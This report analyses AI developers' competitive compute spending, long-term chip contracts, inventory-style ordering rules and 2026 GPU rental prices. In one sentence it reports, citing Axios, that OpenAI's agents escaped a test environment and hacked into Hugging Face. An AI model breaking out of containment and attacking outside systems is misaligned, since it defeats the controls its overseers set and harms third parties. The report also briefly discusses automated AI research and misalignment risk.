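Part of this argument has weakened since 2024, because the companies can no longer justify every increase by saying that they can easily afford it. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They have kept increasing their budgets anyway, which fits Cahn's view that competition drives the spending but would also make sense if they had more customers than they could serve.

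Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on a July 2024 earnings call that underinvesting in AI was a dramatically greater risk than overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for spare capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

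These statements depend on a comparison of two losses. Let p be the chance that demand turns out to be strong, U the loss from having built too little if it does, and O the loss from having built too much if it does not. Building is the better bet when

p > O ÷ (O + U)

If building too little would cost a company $300 billion and building too much would cost it $100 billion, it should build whenever the chance of strong demand is above 25%. A company can therefore have good reason to build even if it thinks strong demand is unlikely.

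Building too much can hurt a smaller company more. A hyperscaler can use spare chips for advertising, search or its own models, and its older businesses can absorb a loss. A neocloud that borrowed to buy its chips could go bankrupt. If it would lose three times as much by building too much as by building too little, it should build only if the chance of strong demand is above 75%. Pichai and Zuckerberg were speaking for two of the richest companies in the world, so their reasoning may be poor advice for the companies that follow them.

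Buntz also points to the personal risk to executives. An executive who overspends along with everyone else can say the whole industry made the same mistake, but one who wrongly holds back has no such excuse, and shareholders may be less forgiving. This is Buntz's own reasoning, and executives are unlikely to confirm it in public.

### Are companies simply meeting demand?

Companies that face the same surge in customers will raise their spending at the same time even if they ignore one another. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told Bloomberg that the company was seeing a "vertical wall of demand", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Friar was responding to doubts about OpenAI's internal revenue and user targets, so she was partly defending the company.

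Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their spending plans during 2026, which fits either explanation. How fully companies use their chips is better evidence, and it is mixed. Anthropic's premium for short-term capacity suggests real demand, but Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 did not point to a general shortage.

The two explanations also overlap. Two developers that each expect to win the same customer will both forecast strong demand and order chips, although only one will make the sale. Cloud companies then count those orders as demand. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion, partly to keep up with OpenAI and with Google itself. A cloud company can therefore be right that it is only serving its customers, even if those customers are buying to keep up with one another.

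Economic theory gives some reason to expect competition to hold spending back. Gui and Dai model two developers that first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition reduces the reward for more capability because the developers divide the customers between them, and because each one's revenue rises more slowly with capability when the other is improving too. Both therefore give more weight to the cost of electricity than a monopolist would, and are less willing to build the most capable model they can. In the contest model, each firm also spends less when there are four firms than when there are two, although total spending can still be higher with four.

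In Gui and Dai's numerical experiments, the restraint also disappears when the market is large enough, and both developers push to the highest capability. In one case based on real-world data, this happens once the market's potential passes $170.5 billion. They think a market of that size is plausible because AI investment in the United States reached $285.88 billion in 2025.

That comparison is weak because investment measures what companies spend, not what customers will pay. OpenAI and Anthropic together had less than $18 billion of revenue in 2025. But by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was earning about $17 billion a quarter, so $170.5 billion no longer looks far away. In Gui and Dai's model, only one developer stays in business when the market is small. The model also covers a single period, so a rival cannot catch up and a developer cannot use one AI model to help build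 the next.

### Using AI to do AI research

Developers now have another reason to fear falling behind. If AI can do much of the work of improving AI, the company with the best model and the most compute may improve faster than its competitors and widen its lead. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a shift of research work from people to machines. It reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Half of the 130 research staff who answered a March survey thought they were producing at least about four times as much as they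 would without AI, but Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

One experiment shows why this work needs compute. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It measured how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. People had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

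An agent at $22.50 an hour is cheap compared with a skilled researcher, so a company can run hundreds of them if it has the chips. Anthropic thinks research progress now depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a team can run and how quickly it gets results. A company that agrees will see a shortage of chips as a limit on its research, even if it has enough to serve its customers.

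Basu (2026) reported in *AI's great divergence* that Claude led fewer than 1% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in February and more than a quarter by August, with people still supervising. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that Anthropic's models were advancing at nearly twice their historical pace and believed that AI itself accounted for much of the increase. Basu also wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first OpenAI release to reach the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI compares that level to giving every researcher another highly capable engineer.

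Faster progress makes a delay more costly. If models improve twice as fast as before, a company that is three months behind is missing as much progress as one that was six months behind used to be. The contest model can include this by making the shares of the prize more sensitive to spending:

share = own spending^r ÷ sum of every firm's spending^r

spending per firm = r × V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

When r is 1, this is the original contest, and a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 67% of the prize. When r is 1.5, it wins 74%. If the prize is still $400 billion, raising r from 1 to 1.5 makes two equal firms spend $150 billion each instead of $100 billion, and each firm's profit falls from $100 billion to $50 billion.

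Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about losing to rivals is weaker evidence than a forecast. Still, it gives Anthropic's managers a reason for spending on research compute that they can defend to shareholders.

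Automated research could also be less decisive than developers expect. Rivals have automated their research too, and if everyone speeds up equally, nobody gains a lead. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but accepts that the trends it plots may flatten, that more compute may not produce good judgement about which problems to study, and that the supply of chips and energy may become the limit. If supply is the limit, companies compete harder for chips, because one can run more experiments only if another runs fewer.

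### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Many people at the leading developers would like the option of a slower race. In July 2026, 1,224 of their employees signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signers did not call for an immediate slowdown. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

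Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or temporarily pause its development if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", as quoted by Lawfare. The company wants several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026), and has argued that a pause by one company would have little effect if others raced ahead. It kept this position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not limit the pace of its development unless the whole industry does.

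In the contest model, two firms that agree to halve their spending each make $150 billion instead of $100 billion, but either could make $167 billion by secretly breaking the agreement. Neither can safely rely on the other's promise, so an agreement needs some way for each firm to check the other's spending.

The same figures show why such an agreement could cause legal trouble. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less and sharing the extra profit, and a pact to train fewer models could look much the same from outside. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public. Government involvement would help with this problem, which is one reason for developers to ask for it.

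The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one, whatever China did. Sceptics noted that Anthropic called for a pause mechanism days after it confidentially filed to sell shares, and thought the call might be a business strategy. Axios reported that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

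A company can stop training models on its own for a while. Axios reported that OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that was a response to a security failure, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, has since described pacing development as "in everyone's interest".

An industry-wide pause would also reduce demand for compute less than it might seem. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and a pause could free much of that. But developers short of capacity could use the freed chips to serve customers, and they would still have to pay for any capacity they had reserved under take-or-pay contracts.

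## Buying compute years before demand is known

A developer has to decide how much compute to buy long before it knows how many customers it will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. If revenue grows between fivefold and tenfold a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion could have anywhere from $250 billion to $1 trillion two years later.

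### Why the order comes first

A data centre cannot open until its land, grid connection, building, cooling and chips are all in place. Lenders to data centre developers also want a customer's signed promise to pay, and sometimes further security. Nvidia proposed guaranteeing the financing for a planned OpenAI site in Ohio, but later cut the proposed guarantee from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

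Anthropic's contracts show how far ahead a developer buys compute. It signed with Microsoft in November 2025 for capacity that starts a year later and runs until mid-2033. By October 2026 it had also committed to buy computing capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Long contracts add to the risk, because a company that signs for seven years needs enough customers throughout.

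A company that waits can still rent compute at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, but it pays more and may not find enough.

### How much to order

Businesses that must order stock before they know their sales use a standard rule, which textbooks usually explain with a newspaper seller who cannot return unsold papers. Let p be the revenue from a unit of compute that customers use, c its cost, and s the amount the company can get for a unit that its customers do not want. One more unit earns p − c if demand is high enough to need it and loses c − s if it is not. If F is the probability that the company has already bought enough, another unit is worth buying as long as

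(1 − F) × (p − c) > F × (c − s)

The company should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens at

F = (p − c) ÷ (p − s)

In other words, it should buy enough to meet demand with probability F. The table shows the result when p is 2.5 and c is 1. The last column assumes demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 10 GW.

| Resale value of unused compute (s) | Probability of having enough (F) | Order (GW) |
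|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 9.5 |

In all three cases, the company orders more than the 6 GW it expects to need on average. It orders most when it can resell spare compute for nearly what it paid. High rents, such as those of 2026, therefore encourage larger commitments.

The result depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $1.80 of revenue per dollar of compute. But much of that compute went to research. Kahn reports that serving customers cost only $2.4 billion, on revenue of $16.3 billion, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar. If unused compute is worth nothing, the rule gives 45% using $1.80 and 85% using $6.80. The $6.80 figure is the better guide for capacity that would only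 serve customers, although the next customer may pay less than the average one.

The resale value, s, is just as uncertain. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX about its contracts with Anthropic, SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the contracts ended (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). This suggests a high s, though SpaceX was arguing at the time that its business did not depend on Anthropic.

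Resale prices would also fall when a developer most needed to resell, because if demand for AI disappoints, many companies will have spare chips at once. A developer that assumes s is 0.9 because the market is tight would aim for 94%, but if s turned out to be 0.3 in a slump, the right target would have been 68%. Developers can also use spare chips for more research, which gives the chips some value even if nobody will rent them.

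The rule also assumes that a company short of compute loses the sale, so the 75% in the table applies when the company can't rent extra capacity. If it can always rent more at short notice for 1.5, a shortage costs it only the extra 0.5. With s at 0.5, it should then contract for enough compute to cover demand only 50% of the time.

### If demand comes a year late

The rule maximises average profit but does not account for the chance that one bad year bankrupts the company. Amodei described this risk to Patel in February. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

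Smaller forecasting errors than that are easy to make. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the compute bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei said Anthropic therefore bought enough compute for strong growth but not for a full tenfold rise, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. He thought some unnamed rivals had not worked out the risks they were taking.

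Amodei had said that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" might exist within one to two years. Patel argued that anyone who believed this should want as much compute as possible, because even without customers, a developer could use it to improve its own models. Amodei replied that even if the technology arrived on time, the revenue might take another year or two, or even five. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year was much better than $300 billion, Patel said it was if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

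Amodei also gave a simple model in which a developer's profit depends mainly on its forecast of demand. The developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, and each dollar spent on serving customers brings in $3. The middle row of the table is Amodei's example, and the other two rows apply the same ratio to different levels of demand.

| Compute that customers need ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute left for research ($ billion) | Profit before other costs ($ billion) |
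|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 70 | −10 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 210 | 30 | 110 |

When demand is low, the developer loses money but has plenty of compute for research, while high demand brings a large profit but leaves less compute for its next model. Consistent with this, Anthropic said in its prospectus that its compute costs fell as a share of revenue because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance, according to Zinner.

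A developer can guard against bankruptcy by limiting its order to what it could pay for in a bad year:

largest safe order = (revenue in a bad year + reserves − other costs) ÷ cost per gigawatt

Suppose the company in the earlier example pays $12 billion a year for each gigawatt, within the $10–15 billion range that Amodei gave, and earns $30 billion from each gigawatt that customers use. It has $30 billion in reserves and spends $40 billion a year on staff and other costs. There is a one-in-ten chance that demand will be 2.8 GW or less, which would bring in at most $84 billion. If demand is 2.8 GW and nobody rents the spare capacity, the company could survive an order of at most about 6.2 GW. The 8 GW order given by the inventory rule would leave it $22 billion short.

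Anthropic appears to use a test of this kind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills. Under this test, a company with larger reserves can safely order more, and in the example every extra $12 billion of cash pays for another gigawatt. A company can therefore use money from investors to order more compute before it gains any new customers.

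Anthropic's revenue has since proved hard to forecast. Annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*. It reached about $68 billion in the third quarter, whereas growth of tenfold a year from January would have brought it to only about $42 billion by mid-August. But growth was already slowing, from a pace of about 35-fold a year between the first and second quarters to less than fivefold a year between the second and third.

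Reserving too little compute probably cost Anthropic much less than reserving far too much would have. If short-term compute costs 50% more than compute under a long contract, which is only a guess, about $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter was a premium. If it had reserved the same capacity for seven years and never needed it, it would have owed about $93 billion. This comparison leaves out any customers Anthropic lost for lack of compute.

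### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports of Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the October prospectus left the total blank and reporters had to add up the contracts themselves. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts contracts at their highest possible value, while other reports count only what Anthropic cannot cancel.

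| Total ($ billion) | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 441 | The part of seven contracts, worth $630 billion in all, that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
| At least 475 | Compute bought from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller cloud companies | Kahn |
| 542–567 | $417 billion of compute deals, plus $125–150 billion of capacity for delivery in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| 671.5 | Signed compute contracts at face value, including maximum amounts | AIStockWire |
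| Up to 750 | The $475 billion plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| 900.9 | All purchase commitments and leases in the amended filing of 10 November, mostly for compute | EconoTimes |

Even the "at least" $475 billion includes the full $120.5 billion of the SpaceX agreements, which Anthropic can end early. Zinner points out that the contracts' total does not show how much Anthropic must pay whatever happens, because some have minimum payments, some let either side leave and some depend on future deliveries.

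The payments are spread over almost two decades. Anthropic expects to owe $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by about 70% from its third-quarter pace to cover these payments alone at that average rate.

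For now Anthropic can pay, with enough cash and available credit to cover the first year's payments about three times. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to Sean. Its share offering in November raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn, just over 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Those contracts would pass some of the risk to the customers, who would have to forecast their own use of AI.

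### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Sean calculates that the minimum payments to the three suppliers average about $34 billion a year.

The SpaceX agreements are easier to leave, though harder than at first. In May 2026, SpaceX wrote in its share-offering document that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either company could leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). By June, SpaceX had added that neither could do so in the first three months. By October, the price was set to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, and neither side could give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and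 March 2027 on the other.

If either side gave notice on those dates, the agreements would end in April and May 2027. Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion from November until then, less than a fifth of the headline $120.5 billion.

For a buyer, an exit clause works like a high resale price. A company that can leave a three-year contract on three months' notice wastes at most about 8% of the contract's cost, so s is about 0.92 and the inventory rule gives 95%. But SpaceX can leave too. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. If compute becomes scarcer, SpaceX could take the chips back for its own models or ask for a higher price, just when the chips would be hardest for Anthropic to replace.

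### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has signed about $730.4 billion of compute contracts, according to AIStockWire, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of these contracts have no published exit terms. Anthropic's commitments look more rigid than OpenAI's partly because Anthropic has had to publish them.

OpenAI's plans for total compute spending have also changed. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a figure of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in a July presentation. In another July report, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, Hess (2026) put the new projection at $750 billion by 2030. The two July figures may cover different periods or different kinds of spending. Both are plans, which OpenAI can revise more easily than signed contracts.

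According to Stan, OpenAI also lowered its forecast for cash burn to $278 billion. If it expects to spend more on compute and still burn less cash, it must be counting on more revenue or lower costs elsewhere.

### Why one reservation leads to another

Because new capacity takes a year or two to build, the amount available next year is nearly fixed. When one developer reserves part of it, less is left for the others. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that it will need another unit of compute next year. The unit would earn 2.5 if needed and resell for 0.5 if not. Reserving it now costs 1, so the expected gain is

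0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.70

If the developer waits until it knows its demand, it pays 1.2 but buys only if it needs the unit, and the expected gain is

0.6 × (2.5 − 1.2) = 0.78

Waiting is better if the developer is sure to find capacity later. If rivals reserve so much that the developer has only a 60% chance of finding any, the expected gain from waiting falls to about 0.47, and it should sign now. Its reservation makes waiting riskier for other developers, so each tries to sign before the others. They reserve further and further ahead until the risk of misjudging demand outweighs the risk of finding no capacity.

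Good evidence supports parts of this process. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the market for compute is "intensely competitive", and Amodei has said that a shortage could send Anthropic's customers to competitors. Hess reports that OpenAI raised its spending projection to give its models an edge while companies were competing hard for compute. The claim that one company's reservation caused another's is an inference, because rising customer demand would also make both order more.

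Rivals often reserve capacity for the same customers, so developers can end up with too much compute. Resale prices would then be low, even though a high expected resale value (s) encouraged the reservations.

### What a delayed release costs

Fixed bills also change what a developer loses when it holds back a model, for instance to test it for longer. A developer that pays for compute only as it uses it saves the cost of serving the model during the delay. A developer that has already reserved the chips saves nothing:

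cost of a month's delay = lost revenue − compute cost avoided

In the earlier example, the best model brought in an extra $1.5 billion of revenue a month, half of which went to inference. A month's delay costs that developer $750 million if it pays for compute by use, or the full $1.5 billion if its compute bill is fixed and the reserved chips sit idle. If it can use those chips for research or for customers of its older models, and that work is worth $500 million a month, the delay costs $1 billion. A developer that is short of compute, as Anthropic was in the third quarter, would find such uses easily, so fixed bills add most to the cost of delay when a developer has reserved too much.

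Anthropic's compute payments for the year starting October 2026 average about $194 million a day, and the company warned investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The idea that such commitments lead to earlier model releases is an inference from these contracts. None of the accounts of Anthropic's filing describes a model that the company released early to pay for its compute.

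Anthropic can also afford to wait because of its reserves. A three-month delay that cost $4.5 billion would use about 2% of the cash and credit it has available after the share offering. A delay would be harder to afford after 2027, when Anthropic's annual payments are due to be much larger, unless its revenue has grown to match.

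## What a GPU-hour costs and why rents rose in 2026

Over several years, the rent cloud companies charge for chips has to cover the cost of buying and running them, or the companies would stop buying them. In any given month, the rent depends more on how many chips are idle. Rents fell in 2024 and 2025 as cloud companies competed to fill their new machines, then rose steeply in 2026, when customers wanted more chips than the companies had.

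### What it costs to provide an hour

The capital recovery factor converts a chip's purchase price into equal yearly payments that return the money with interest:

capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders want, and n is the number of years in which the chip earns rent. The cost of an hour is then

cost per GPU-hour = purchase price × capital recovery factor ÷ hours sold per year + power and operating costs per hour sold

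Suppose an accelerator costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, the cost of capital is 10%, and the company expects to rent it out for five years. The company then has to recover 26.4% of that cost, or about $13,200, each year. If it sells 80% of the hours, capital costs $1.88 per hour sold. If the chip earns rent for only three years, the company has to recover 40.2% each year, and capital costs $2.87 per hour sold.

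Running the chip costs much less. An accelerator that draws 2 kilowatts uses 16 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If staff, repairs and data-centre space cost $4,000 a year, they add 57 cents to each hour sold. The total is $2.61 an hour over five years, or $3.60 over three.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Capital cost per hour sold ($) |
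|---|---|
| Original case: $50,000, 10%, five years, 80% utilisation | 1.88 |
| Three years of rent | 2.87 |
| 60% utilisation | 2.51 |
| 7% cost of capital | 1.74 |
| 15% cost of capital | 2.13 |
| Purchase price of $80,000 | 3.01 |

Cloud companies borrow at very different interest rates. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on almost all of its debt because most of the customers behind that debt have top credit ratings, but buyers of its newer bonds want 15% to 16%. The chip in the example costs 39 cents an hour more at 15% than at 7%.

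### Why idle chips lower prices

Once a company owns a chip, it owes the $13,200 a year whether or not anyone rents the chip. Renting it out adds little cost beyond electricity, so almost any rent is better than leaving it idle.

Suppose a provider charges $3 an hour and sells half its hours, earning $1.50 per available hour. If cutting the price to $2.20 raises utilisation to 80%, it earns $1.76 and spends only 5 cents more on electricity. It still loses money, because its full cost is about $2.09 per available hour, but it loses less than before. Its competitors have the same reason to cut, so rents can stay below full cost as long as many chips are idle.

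When every chip is busy, a provider gains no customers by cutting its price and loses few by raising it. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, explains how providers set on-demand prices. They usually fix a price and leave it alone for long periods, lowering it if too many chips are idle and raising it if they are full and expect to stay full. Changes in demand therefore show up in utilisation before they show up in the on-demand price.

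### Why long contracts cost less per hour

Most of the money in the rental market comes from contracts of at least six months. Large neoclouds prefer terms of two or three years, and AI developers that want 50 megawatts or more at once usually sign for four or five. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compiles what providers earn per megawatt under contracts of different lengths. At roughly 2 kilowatts per accelerator, as before, a megawatt provides about 4.4 million GPU-hours a year. The last column uses this figure to convert revenue into an approximate hourly rent per GPU, assuming the customer pays for every hour.

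| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year ($ million) | Rent per GPU-hour ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about 40 | about 9.10 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, estimate by the bank HSBC) | 22–50 | 5.00–11.40 |
| Three years (IREN, a neocloud) | more than 20 | more than 4.50 |
| Five years (IREN and Nscale) | 9.7–18.7 | 2.20–4.30 |

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and used $40 billion as its yearly revenue. Only the shortest contracts match that revenue figure. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that building a megawatt costs $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years. The cheapest five-year contract may barely cover that cost, although the building and power connection should outlast the contract.

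Providers accept lower rents on long contracts partly because they expect short-term rents to fall. Suppose the short-term rent is $4 an hour today and will drop by 25% a year. At a 10% cost of capital, five years of this falling rent are worth the same as a constant $2.57 an hour. If chips rented short-term would also sit idle a fifth of the time, the equivalent is $2.06. A provider that expects this should prefer a five-year contract at $2.10 to renting by the month at a rate that starts at $4. A long contract also makes borrowing cheaper.

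The same method gives a rough idea of what the market expects. The best-paid five-year contract in the table, at $18.7 million a year, is worth about as much as short-term revenue that starts at $40 million and falls by 45% a year. Providers may expect a smaller fall, because a long contract also brings cheaper loans and fewer idle hours, and some of the contracts may have been signed before rents rose. Even so, few providers seem to expect to earn 2026's short-term rents for five years.

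### The fall in rents and the rise in 2026

The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, has the longest price record. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 rents. The one-year and on-demand ranges cover the middle half of the prices collected, and the composite index combines many kinds of rental.

| Period | One-year contract ($ per hour) | On-demand ($ per hour) | Composite index ($ per hour) |
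|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out | – |

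Rent on one-year contracts fell by more than 40% between early 2023 and October 2025. Providers had plenty of chips and cut prices to keep them in use before the next generation, Blackwell, arrived with a lower cost per calculation. SemiAnalysis noted meaningful declines in on-demand prices within a single month.

The midpoint of the one-year range for H100 rents rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 and $2.40 in April, though most observers had expected Blackwell to push rents down further. SemiAnalysis attributes the change mainly to agents, along with image and video generation and wider use of open-weight models. By March, half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or the slightly newer H200s had none, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

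Short-term rents for newer chips rose much further. Ornn, which runs a trading platform for compute, publishes a price index for several Nvidia chips, including the B200 from the Blackwell generation. The readings below come from the investor Tunguz, a forecast of H200 rents in FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), and two news reports, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) and CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). The first two H200 figures are calculated from the B200 price and its gap to the H200, both given by Tunguz.

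| Date in 2026 | H100 ($ per hour) | H200 ($ per hour) | B200 ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | – | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| April | – | 3.15 | 4.95 |
| Mid-June | – | 3.47–3.78 | – |
| Early August | 2.69 | – | – |
| Early September | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 |
| Early December | – | – | 8.92 |

The B200's rent nearly quadrupled in nine months, and the H200's more than doubled in six. Tunguz pointed out that the jumps in B200 rents came around the release of major AI models, some of which need the chip's larger memory to handle long inputs. But developers release models so often that some jumps would fall near a release by chance.

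H100 prices were less steady. A financial contract tied to Ornn's H100 price reached a record $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). In September, 정 reported that companies that could not get enough newer chips were turning to H100s, which then rented for about half the price of a B200.

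Open-weight models also help sustain demand for older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a company can run such models on rented chips for 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens if it keeps the chips fully busy. Ornn earns money from trading in compute, so it benefits when people believe older chips hold their value. People also dispute whether high rents show how long chips last.

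Advertised prices rose most for the newest chips and fell for the oldest. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median price of chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. The rise for the newest group is partly due to a change in which chips were available, because hardly anyone could rent a B200 in October 2024.

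Cloud companies also raised their advertised prices. The neocloud Nebius increased its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). This brought its H100 price to $4.50, up from $2.95 in May, and its price for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, to $9.50, up from $6.10. These rates apply to a fairly small part of Nebius's business, so they are a better indicator of the market than of its revenue.

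### Why published prices disagree

In autumn 2026, sources gave four quite different prices for an hour on an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two of them, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a third.

| Measure | Price ($ per hour) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction index, 16 October | 2.74 | Completed rentals from neoclouds, with more weight on large ones |
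| Advertised median, mid-October | 3.53 | 36 on-demand list prices from 34 providers |
| Nebius's rate from 1 October | 4.50 | One provider's on-demand list price |
| Implied price, 28 November | 2.95 | A calculation from other prices |

The transaction index is probably the lowest because customers who rent many hours can bargain, and the index gives their rentals more weight. An advertised median counts a small provider's list price as much as a large one's. It can also include prices at which no GPUs are available, since a sold-out provider can leave its old price on its website.

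An implied price is inferred from something else, such as a financial contract whose value depends on future rents, so it reflects traders' expectations as well as today's rent. In late November, EconoTimes gave implied prices of $9.52 for the B200, $10.85 for the B300 and $6.88 for the H200 but did not explain how it calculated them. A few days later, Ornn's index had the B200 at $8.92, which suggests that the B200 figure is roughly right.

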